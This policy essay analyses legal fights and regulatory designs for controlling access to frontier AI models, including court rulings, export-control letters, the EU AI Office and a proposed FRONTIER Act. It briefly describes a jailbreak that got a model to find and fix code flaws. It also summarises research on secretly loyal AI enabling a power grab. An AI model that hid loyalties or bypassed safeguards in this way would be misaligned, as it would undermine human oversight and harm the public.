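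On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result, two to one. It was reviewing the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers anyone who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains the reasoning. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, with or without a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for what it does with Claude were irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk simply for enforcing terms that the Pentagon finds too strict.

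The judges also disagreed about motive and fairness. The majority believed the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. It found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. According to The Next Web's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had given less weight to such refusals. The main incident the government cited in her court involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

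On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicted that the court would agree, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

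One judge found retaliation and two did not; Henderson, who dissented, addressed only the meaning of the statute. The Pentagon did have a real interest. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that an armed force can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses, and Lin herself accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes. But that interest explains cancelling a contract much better than it explains Hegseth's attempt to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The breadth of that attempt, together with the email about a new contract, makes punishment the more plausible explanation for at least part of what the government did.

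The appeals court's reading would worry developers even if nobody had meant to punish Anthropic. In asking for a rehearing, the company argued that the decision leaves American firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Suppose officials ask a developer to remove a hospital network from its partner list, and the developer thinks they are wrong. If it also sells to the armed forces, it has to consider how objecting might hurt it with other departments, and it may well give way even if nobody threatens it.

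### Licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, have very different politics, but both have concluded that the government now runs a licensing system. On the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch, the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." Neither group is neutral, since the center regularly opposes the administration and the foundation filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the supply-chain case.

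The administration describes the text of the order accurately. A licensing law makes companies apply for permission, lets an official refuse, and penalises anyone who goes ahead without it. Section 3 does none of this, and Just Security argues that it could not lawfully do so because the order invokes no statute that would support it. OpenAI didn't break any law by planning an open launch, and it got its general release within two weeks.

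The account is much weaker as a description of what a developer faces. The government had just used export controls against Anthropic when officials made their request to OpenAI, so OpenAI could see what a refusal might lead to even without a written penalty. The CNBC report and Anthropic's joint review of applicants also suggest that officials can refuse individual partners, as a licensing office does.

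No developer of a covered model appears to have turned down a request and released the model anyway. If one did so and nothing happened, the administration's description would be much more credible. If the government used some other legal tool against the developer, the critics would be right. Until then, "licensing" seems fair as a description of how the system works but misleading about its legal status.

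Both applicants and developers would be better off under a formal licensing law, which would normally give them published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. An informal system can hold up a release just as effectively without offering any of these. It is also harder to challenge in court, because a company that agreed to a request has no order to contest, and a hospital left off a partner list may not know that an official objected.

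### Full government control

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggested a more drastic arrangement, in which the government directs how a company supplies its model. In the most extreme version, the government would own the leading developers or run a single national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The government could run such a programme without nationalising any company by paying private contractors, as it does for fighter jets. Other proposals would classify the most sensitive AI research, so companies could continue it only under government security rules.

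Full government control would solve some problems that the present system does not address. The government would know about every model from the start of training, including how staff used it before release. It would not need to release a model early to earn back the cost of computing power, and it could protect the weights with the methods it uses for weapons designs.

The drawback is that a single institution would decide which systems to train and release, who may use them and when to shut them down. In the February dispute, Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Whether a private company should have that kind of veto is debatable, but in a state-run project only officials who answered to the president could have refused. Customers turned down by the national project would also have no other provider to try, whereas a hospital turned down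 by Anthropic can still go to OpenAI.

In a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain why executive control of highly capable AI is more dangerous than an ordinary state monopoly. Anyone who seizes power normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check, especially if only a few leaders had access to the best models or had secretly trained them to be loyal. The researchers propose safeguards to preserve other people's ability to refuse. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, forbid partisan use of state systems, and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Developers would share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies and have outsiders check models for hidden loyalties.

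The Center for American Progress proposes mandatory disclosure, court review, and possibly a right for Congress to override the president as safeguards on the power to restrict a model. Running a national project is a greater power and would need these safeguards at least as much, but they would be harder to apply because judges and legislators would depend on the project's own staff to learn what its models could do.

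## Giving the decision to a regulator

Congress could move access decisions from developers and the White House to a regulator, meaning an agency with a task set by law, published rules and permanent staff. It has given regulators similar decisions over nuclear power, dangerous pathogens and drugs. None of these is much like software, but the agencies have existed long enough for the faults in their design to show.

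### Nuclear power

In October 1945, the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers hold top posts in the peacetime nuclear programme. Many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb lobbied against it. Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian commission instead, and President Truman came to support this. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put five civilians in charge and gave the armed forces a liaison committee, whose objections could go up to the president.

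The new Atomic Energy Commission, supervised by a joint committee of Congress, owned the country's fissionable material and the plants that made it, and private firms could take part only as its contractors. By 1954 Britain and the Soviet Union were building nuclear power stations, and Congress wanted American companies to build them too. A second Atomic Energy Act let companies own and run reactors under licences from the commission.

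The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage the nuclear industry and judge whether its reactors were safe. Critics came to believe it was neglecting safety, citing its radiation limits and doubts about emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress abolished it. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while research, promotion and weapons went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

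After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that the NRC had kept some of the old promotional attitude despite the split. Later the NRC faced the opposite complaint, that it was too restrictive. It took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to approve two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Congress can separate an agency from the industry's promoters and still leave it exposed to pressure from a president. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to adopt an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had no cause.

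A regulator for AI would start with less expertise than the Atomic Energy Commission had. In 1954, nearly every American who understood reactors had worked for the government or its contractors, whereas most people who understand the strongest AI models today work for the companies it would regulate.

### Pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program is the closest precedent for access decisions, because it decides which laboratories and people may handle "select agents", which are dangerous pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it together. Congress passed the law behind it in 2002, after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001.

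A laboratory applies with a form that lists the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the work and the rooms. Inspectors visit, and the laboratory gets its certificate once it meets every requirement. It may give access only to people with a "legitimate need" (the statute's words, as reproduced by CustomsMobile) and must send their names to the government. The FBI then searches its records for any of the disqualifications listed by Congress. Clearance lasts three years.

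The latest annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program covers 2024. At the end of that year, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had clearance. During the year, the programme made 196 inspections and granted 4,210 individual approvals, including renewals. It refused 18 people, most commonly because they were in the country unlawfully.

That is roughly one refusal for every 234 approvals. The rate is low partly because the FBI checks only whether a person falls into one of the listed categories. Applicants can check and dispute the result, which makes the procedure fair, but the result reveals little about their intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist whose job gave him access to anthrax, sent the 2001 letters. An AI authority that vetted people this way would still need usage logs to catch trusted insiders who misused their access.

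The programme reports no deaths among laboratory workers since it began in 2003, and no known illness among the public from work in regulated laboratories. It did not suspend or revoke any registration in 2024, which could mean laboratories obey the rules or inspectors hesitate to close them. There have also been serious lapses. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that its laboratory at Dugway in Utah had spent years shipping live anthrax that its staff believed was dead.

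The Federal Select Agent Program responds fairly quickly to laboratories it has already approved. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 working days. New applicants can wait much longer. One of the seven laboratories approved in 2024 had applied in 2019, though it may have spent part of that time preparing its rooms and procedures. The programme is also tiny by software standards. At 196 inspections a year, its staff would need about a century to visit the 20,000 organisations in the hypothetical vetting example.

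An AI authority could therefore copy this procedure only for its most restricted tier. It would have helped the invented hospital network a good deal. An inspector would have found the contractors' shared logins and told the hospitals which rule these broke. The hospitals could then have fixed the problem and received a certificate, though they might have waited a year for the inspection.

### Drugs

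In May 2026, while the White House was still drafting its order on AI, Kevin Hassett compared the release of AI models to drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as wanting future models released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The White House soon dropped the comparison. On the day Trump signed the order, his AI adviser David Sacks answered fears of an "FDA for AI" by pointing to the clause that rules out new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

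The FDA got its present powers in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA normally had 60 days to object, after which the company could sell the drug. In September 1960 an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, reached a reviewer named Frances Kelsey. She repeatedly judged the evidence incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

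Kelsey delayed thalidomide without ever refusing it, which is the method Leicht fears in AI reviews. She was right about thalidomide, but an official with worse motives could have used the same power against a harmless drug. Written reasons for a delay help to tell such cases apart, because other experts can check whether the missing evidence matters.

Drug approval shows how a regulator can judge products it did not make. The company runs and pays for the trials, and the FDA's staff examine the results. An AI regulator could likewise make the developer produce the evidence, then repeat the most important tests itself.

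Approval by a regulator can be slow. By the 1980s, many of the FDA's drug reviews took more than two years. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. The FDA now aims to decide on an ordinary application within ten months and a priority one within six, plus two months at the start for most new compounds. Even a six-month review of an AI model would use up nearly all of the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones in cybersecurity. The fees have also raised a worry about industry influence, since they pay for more than half of the drug programme and the FDA negotiates their terms with the industry every five years.

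### Where software differs

An inspector can count vials and weigh plutonium to check that none is missing. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories reported nine losses of select agents in 2024. One was later found, and the other eight were errors in the records. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original files in place, so a regulator can't detect the theft by checking whether anything is missing.

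A drug stays the same after approval, so if thousands of patients took it safely in a trial, doctors have good evidence about how it will affect the next million. A model's abilities can grow after a test if the developer trains it further or a user gives it better tools and more computing time. Attackers also search for conditions that the testers missed. A one-off certificate would therefore go out of date much sooner for a model than for a drug, and a regulator would need to specify which changes require a new test.

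Drugs and AI systems also differ in who bears the risk. Patients take most of a drug's risk and receive most of its benefit, so the FDA can weigh one against the other for a typical patient. A bank can use a model that is good at hacking to protect its customers, but a criminal can use the same model to harm people who never chose to use it. An AI regulator therefore has to weigh benefits to some people against harms to others, which is a political judgement as well as a technical one.

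### The EU's AI Office

The European Union already has a regulator with power over general-purpose AI models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act. According to the Commission, developers of the most advanced models must notify it that they are building one, then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not formally enforce them until 2 August 2026.

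The EU AI Office's powers are meant to escalate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* starts with the power to demand documents and information, and the law firm WSGR lists the others. The office can get access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and in serious cases request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A lawyer told The Next Web that developers can also be punished for giving misleading answers or blocking evaluations. Developers headquartered in the United States are not exempt.

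The Commission does not appear to have ordered any developer to restrict or withdraw a model so far. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and the developer discuss how to handle risks better. In early August it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about recent cyber incidents. The power to compel answers is valuable because voluntary requests can be slow. The EU had asked for access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed to share it in June.

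Just Security identifies a weakness in the standard the office enforces. Companies must reduce systemic risk, but neither the Act nor its guidance specifies by how much or how to measure the reduction. A developer and the office could therefore disagree in good faith about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. The developer decides first, because the Act does not require approval before release.

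The AI Office also has some of the old Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it, because the European Commission wants Europe to build and use more AI and has given the office part of that work. The office regulates models, so it can do little for an organisation that wants access to one. It could take an unsafe model off the European market, but it could not require Anthropic to add a hospital to its partner list.

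### California and New York

American states have not gone as far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has gone further than either state on outside audits.

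Officials can enforce these laws against a developer that says nothing, lies, or breaks its own framework, but they can't stop a release. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of hacking ability without extra safeguards, then releases one anyway. California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company making $500 million, the level at which the main duties start. If the framework had allowed the release, there would be no breach to punish.

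California nearly enacted a tougher law, SB 1047, which would have made developers build in a way to shut their models down and let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. According to Just Security, critics objected that computing power was a poor measure of risk and that the shutdown rule would deter open-source development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Just Security proposes a narrower power, under which a regulator would test a finished model and could pause its release if the likely harm passed a set level. It compares this to bank stress tests and argues that developers could still train and refine models freely.

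### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed American plan for a regulator. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill (H.R. 9925), led by Jay Obernolte of California. They introduced it on 23 July 2026.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Duties increase with a company's size. The "large" tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, and the "very large" tier at $5 billion and $10 billion. Scott Franklin, one of the Republican sponsors, said in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that this spares startups and other small companies needless red tape.

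| Who | What the bill would let or make them do |
|---|---|
| Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post | Write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, register large developers, receive incident reports, license outside verifiers and order extra assessments |
| Licensed verifiers | Assess very large developers at least every six months, and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours |
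| Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order |
| US Attorney General | Sue for penalties and enforce emergency orders |
| State attorneys general who opt in | Receive reports and sue over breaches of the reporting and assessment duties |

The state laws have no equivalent of the emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce can issue on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The order can apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", so the Secretary could close a model to some users and leave it open to others. The order can also stop the company from using the model internally.

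A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Congress receives a copy of every order within three days. Violations can cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones can lead to prison.

If these provisions had applied to the June shutdown of Fable 5, the Secretary would have had to describe the danger with reasonable particularity. Anthropic said the actual directive gave no specific details. Anthropic could also have argued that the model offered only help that was already publicly available, because weaker models found the same flaws. But the bill's exemption for public information counts only information from "a source other than a foundation model", so the two sides could have disputed whether a rival's AI model was a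 valid comparison. Unless Anthropic raised a constitutional claim, no court could have reviewed the order until the Secretary made it final. The actual export controls lasted 18 days, well within the provisional period.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out another improvised directive. It wouldn't stop an official who cited another ground, such as the supply-chain law the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

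The bill is weaker on independence. The Under Secretary would be the expert, but the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and need only consult them before issuing an order. The Secretary is a member of the president's cabinet and runs a department whose main purpose is to help American business. Congress took twenty years to learn that the Atomic Energy Commission could not both promote an industry and regulate it, and this bill would put the same two duties under one official. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only "if the Secretary has published methods" for one, and so could avoid the assessment by not publishing any.

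Another weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise the computing power threshold at which the law applies but never lower it. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build dangerous models with less computing power, and even an emergency order would not cover a model below the threshold.

The bill would also replace much of what the states have done. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets of the bill's preemption clause, which would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The bill sets no delay for this clause but would give large developers a year to publish their federal frameworks. As written, it could end the state rules before the federal ones take effect.

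The bill does not give anyone the power to choose trusted partners. A developer that confidentially gave a few organisations early access would have to send the Under Secretary a report on the model, but a hospital it turned away would have no one to appeal to. Congress would have to add a separate power to decide who gets access, perhaps modelled on the Select Agent Program.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed to add language on containing models and to hold a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unless the FRONTIER Act becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors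 will have to introduce it again.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI, the government's centre for evaluating AI models, is the obvious candidate to do the testing. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of the Commerce Department, and works with developers under voluntary agreements. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) reported in May that CAISI might get the reviewing role. The June order instead gave the Director of the NSA the crucial decision of where to set the threshold.

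No law establishes CAISI, so an administration can reshape it at will. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and changed its mission. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI.

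The two bills would fit together if CAISI tested models and the Under Secretary decided what to do about the results. Keeping these jobs apart makes sense because developers might be less open with an enforcer. They have shared unreleased models with CAISI partly because it couldn't use what it learned to punish them. A regulator with legal power to demand access would depend less on their goodwill. The administration has also told CAISI to oppose foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American companies. Another agency should take over that promotional task if CAISI's results will determine whether an American company may release a model.

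### Capture, delay and thin expertise

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. AI regulation seems likely to follow this pattern. A few rich companies would deal with the regulator every week, while small defenders such as the hospital network would deal with it once. Those companies also employ most of the experts the regulator would need to hire, and its officials may hope to work for them later.

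The FRONTIER Act responds by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report each year on whether the verifiers are actually independent. The bill has no comparable rules for the Under Secretary's staff, who would be subject only to general ethics law. Barring them from working for a regulated developer for some years after they leave would help, though it would also make recruitment harder.

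The risk of regulatory capture is a strong reason to adopt such rules, but it does little to justify leaving decisions where they are. A developer that decides alone can already favour its own interests, and when the White House keeps its framework secret, companies can lobby it without the public learning what they asked for. If a regulator published its decisions, outsiders could check, for example, whether it admits the developers' big customers more often than similar organisations.

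Delay is a harder objection to answer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary has 180 days to write the main rules, and the largest developers do not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first verifier with capacity to take them on gets a licence. If a verifier got that licence as soon as the rules were ready, the duty would start about eighteen months after the bill became law. At the pace Epoch AI measured, open-weight models would have matched the hacking ability of today's best closed models about a year before then.

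The emergency power needs no such preparation, and it is sensible to use quick, temporary orders for urgent dangers and slower rules for everything else. For ordinary reviews, Congress could adapt the FDA's original approach, which had a 60-day deadline, and let a developer release its model after 30 days unless the regulator objects in writing. The regulator would have to explain any delay and couldn't cause one by failing to answer. For biological capabilities, where one mistake could kill many thousands of people, it would be safer to require explicit approval.

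A regulator can partly make up for limited expertise by spending money. Britain's AISI has shown that a government body can recruit people able to test the strongest models, and fees from developers could pay for similar salaries in the United States. The FRONTIER Act instead relies mainly on licensed verifiers, which may hire specialists as subcontractors. This brings in skills the government lacks, but the Under Secretary must first judge whether a verifier's methods are good enough for it to be licensed. An official who doesn't know how much a token limit affects test results could approve a method that makes a dangerous model look safe.

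## Writing the legal mandate and the right of appeal

A regulator can do only what its statute allows, and anyone it turns away must rely on the same statute to appeal. When the US government cut off users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it relied on a law Congress wrote for exports. That law gave Anthropic very little basis for an appeal, so the episode shows fairly well what a statute on access decisions needs to contain.

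### The letter of 12 June

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its story, reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quotes the main terms. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement would last "until further notice", and the company faced civil and criminal penalties for not complying. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

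Under the export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic could not check every user's status that evening, and leaving the models on for people who merely said they were American would have risked prosecution, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company showed the Amazon report behind the complaint to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She called the government's response "way out of line" with the research, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

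*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Anthropic's account alongside a different one from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that officials used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A written record of the evidence and the earlier request would have let outsiders judge between the two accounts.

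The letter also covered more than the complaint did. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, but that was no obvious reason to take Mythos 5 away from trusted partners who already had it with fewer safeguards.

Technical staff from both sides met at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that this letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. Four days later Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

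By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company had promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power for testing them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the 26 June letter mentioned a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Anthropic was negotiating with an official who could keep its newest product off the market indefinitely. It may have been willing to promise all this anyway, but promises made under that pressure are weak evidence of what it would have agreed to freely.

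### When access counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a certain transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. BIS had never before used one to keep a product from all foreigners.

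The letter cited two provisions. One, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain countries' military intelligence services. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela among those countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported hacking skills gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk, but they know of no precedent for using section 744.22 to restrict every foreign person regardless of country.

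The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had first followed the interagency and public notice process that they read the Act as requiring. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been offered a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access.

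Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Exporting usually means sending an item abroad, but the rules also cover a "deemed export" inside the United States. If a firm in Ohio shows controlled blueprints to an engineer from India, the law treats the firm as having exported them to India. This applies only if the firm "releases" technology or source code to the engineer.

Model weights fit this rule best, because whoever receives them has the technology. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the flaw, but not ordinary users, who never receive the weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

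In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had likewise treated remote use of other software as not being an export. According to Mayer Brown, those opinions were still on its website in June. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government's best argument is that access can let someone copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this. If a rival can rebuild much of a model's skill through hosted access, keeping the weights in the country protects less than it seems to, and a court might accept that access amounts to release.

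Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers two replies. First, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and distillation is only something a user might do with access. Second, the deemed export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make hosted access one. In practice, distillation also usually takes a very large number of requests, which a developer can look for and limit without cutting off a hospital in Norway that sends a few hundred a day.

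Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer containing attack code might itself be an export because the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This avoids the problem about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not their answers, and it did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone make.

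Other laws fit no better. The Treasury already uses sanctions law to keep some cloud services from Russia, but that law bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish a temporary control with technical criteria for dangerous models. Every developer could then read the criteria, though BIS would still have to show that remote use is an export.

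On balance, Lutnick had a good case for keeping the weights from foreign employees but a weak one for keeping the models from foreign customers. Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible", but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and he too doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export.

### The lawsuit that nobody decided

Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral" to its platform, and argued that the directive exceeded the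 export-control statute.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided whether the letter was lawful. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers said that companies building on American AI still faced the threat of "arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for her client, but she was right that the case had settled nothing. An official can end such a lawsuit by withdrawing the order and later send a similar letter to another developer.

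Legion would have struggled even if the case had continued. Most people who challenge a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or lack a legal basis. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section for export controls exempts nearly all decisions under those controls from the Act's rules on public consultation and court review. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) described a constitutional claim as about the only way for an exporter to get into court under the earlier statute. Judges sometimes also hear a claim that an agency has exceeded its powers, as Legion argued, but they usually require a very clear breach.

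The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, addressed this problem in *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991). Congress kept the exemption when it rewrote the statute in 2018. Anthropic could take its dispute with the Pentagon to two courts and win in one, but it had no comparable way to challenge an export letter that took its newest models offline.

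### Free speech and prior restraint

The constitutional claim most likely to succeed concerns prior restraint, which means stopping speech in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because people may censor themselves to stay on good terms with a licensing office, and because outsiders rarely learn what an official has blocked.

The closest precedent involves the same export regulations. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department classed it as a munition and told him he needed a licence. Bernstein challenged the department's rules, and when President Clinton moved such licensing to the Commerce Department in 1996, he challenged the new rules too.

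In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas, much as economists use graphs. It applied three safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under these safeguards, a licensing scheme may restrain speech only for a short, fixed time, must allow quick review by a court, and must put the burden on the government to go to court and prove its case.

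The encryption rules had none of these. The Commerce Department had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. Internal appeals only had to finish "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision. The judges also cited evidence that software vendors avoided criticising the system because they felt at the mercy of the regulators. AI developers that depend on the White House's goodwill have much the same reason to avoid criticising it.

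Lutnick's letter had the same three faults, but they matter constitutionally only if access to a model involves protected speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that courts would probably protect text that people produce with a model but not the weights, which nobody reads and which resemble object code. If so, a novelist cut off from Fable 5 would have a better claim than someone prevented from downloading a model.

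*Bernstein* is also a weak precedent. The full Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could rule again. An earlier decision by a trial judge remains the leading case on encryption and free speech, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California)*, but it does not bind other courts.

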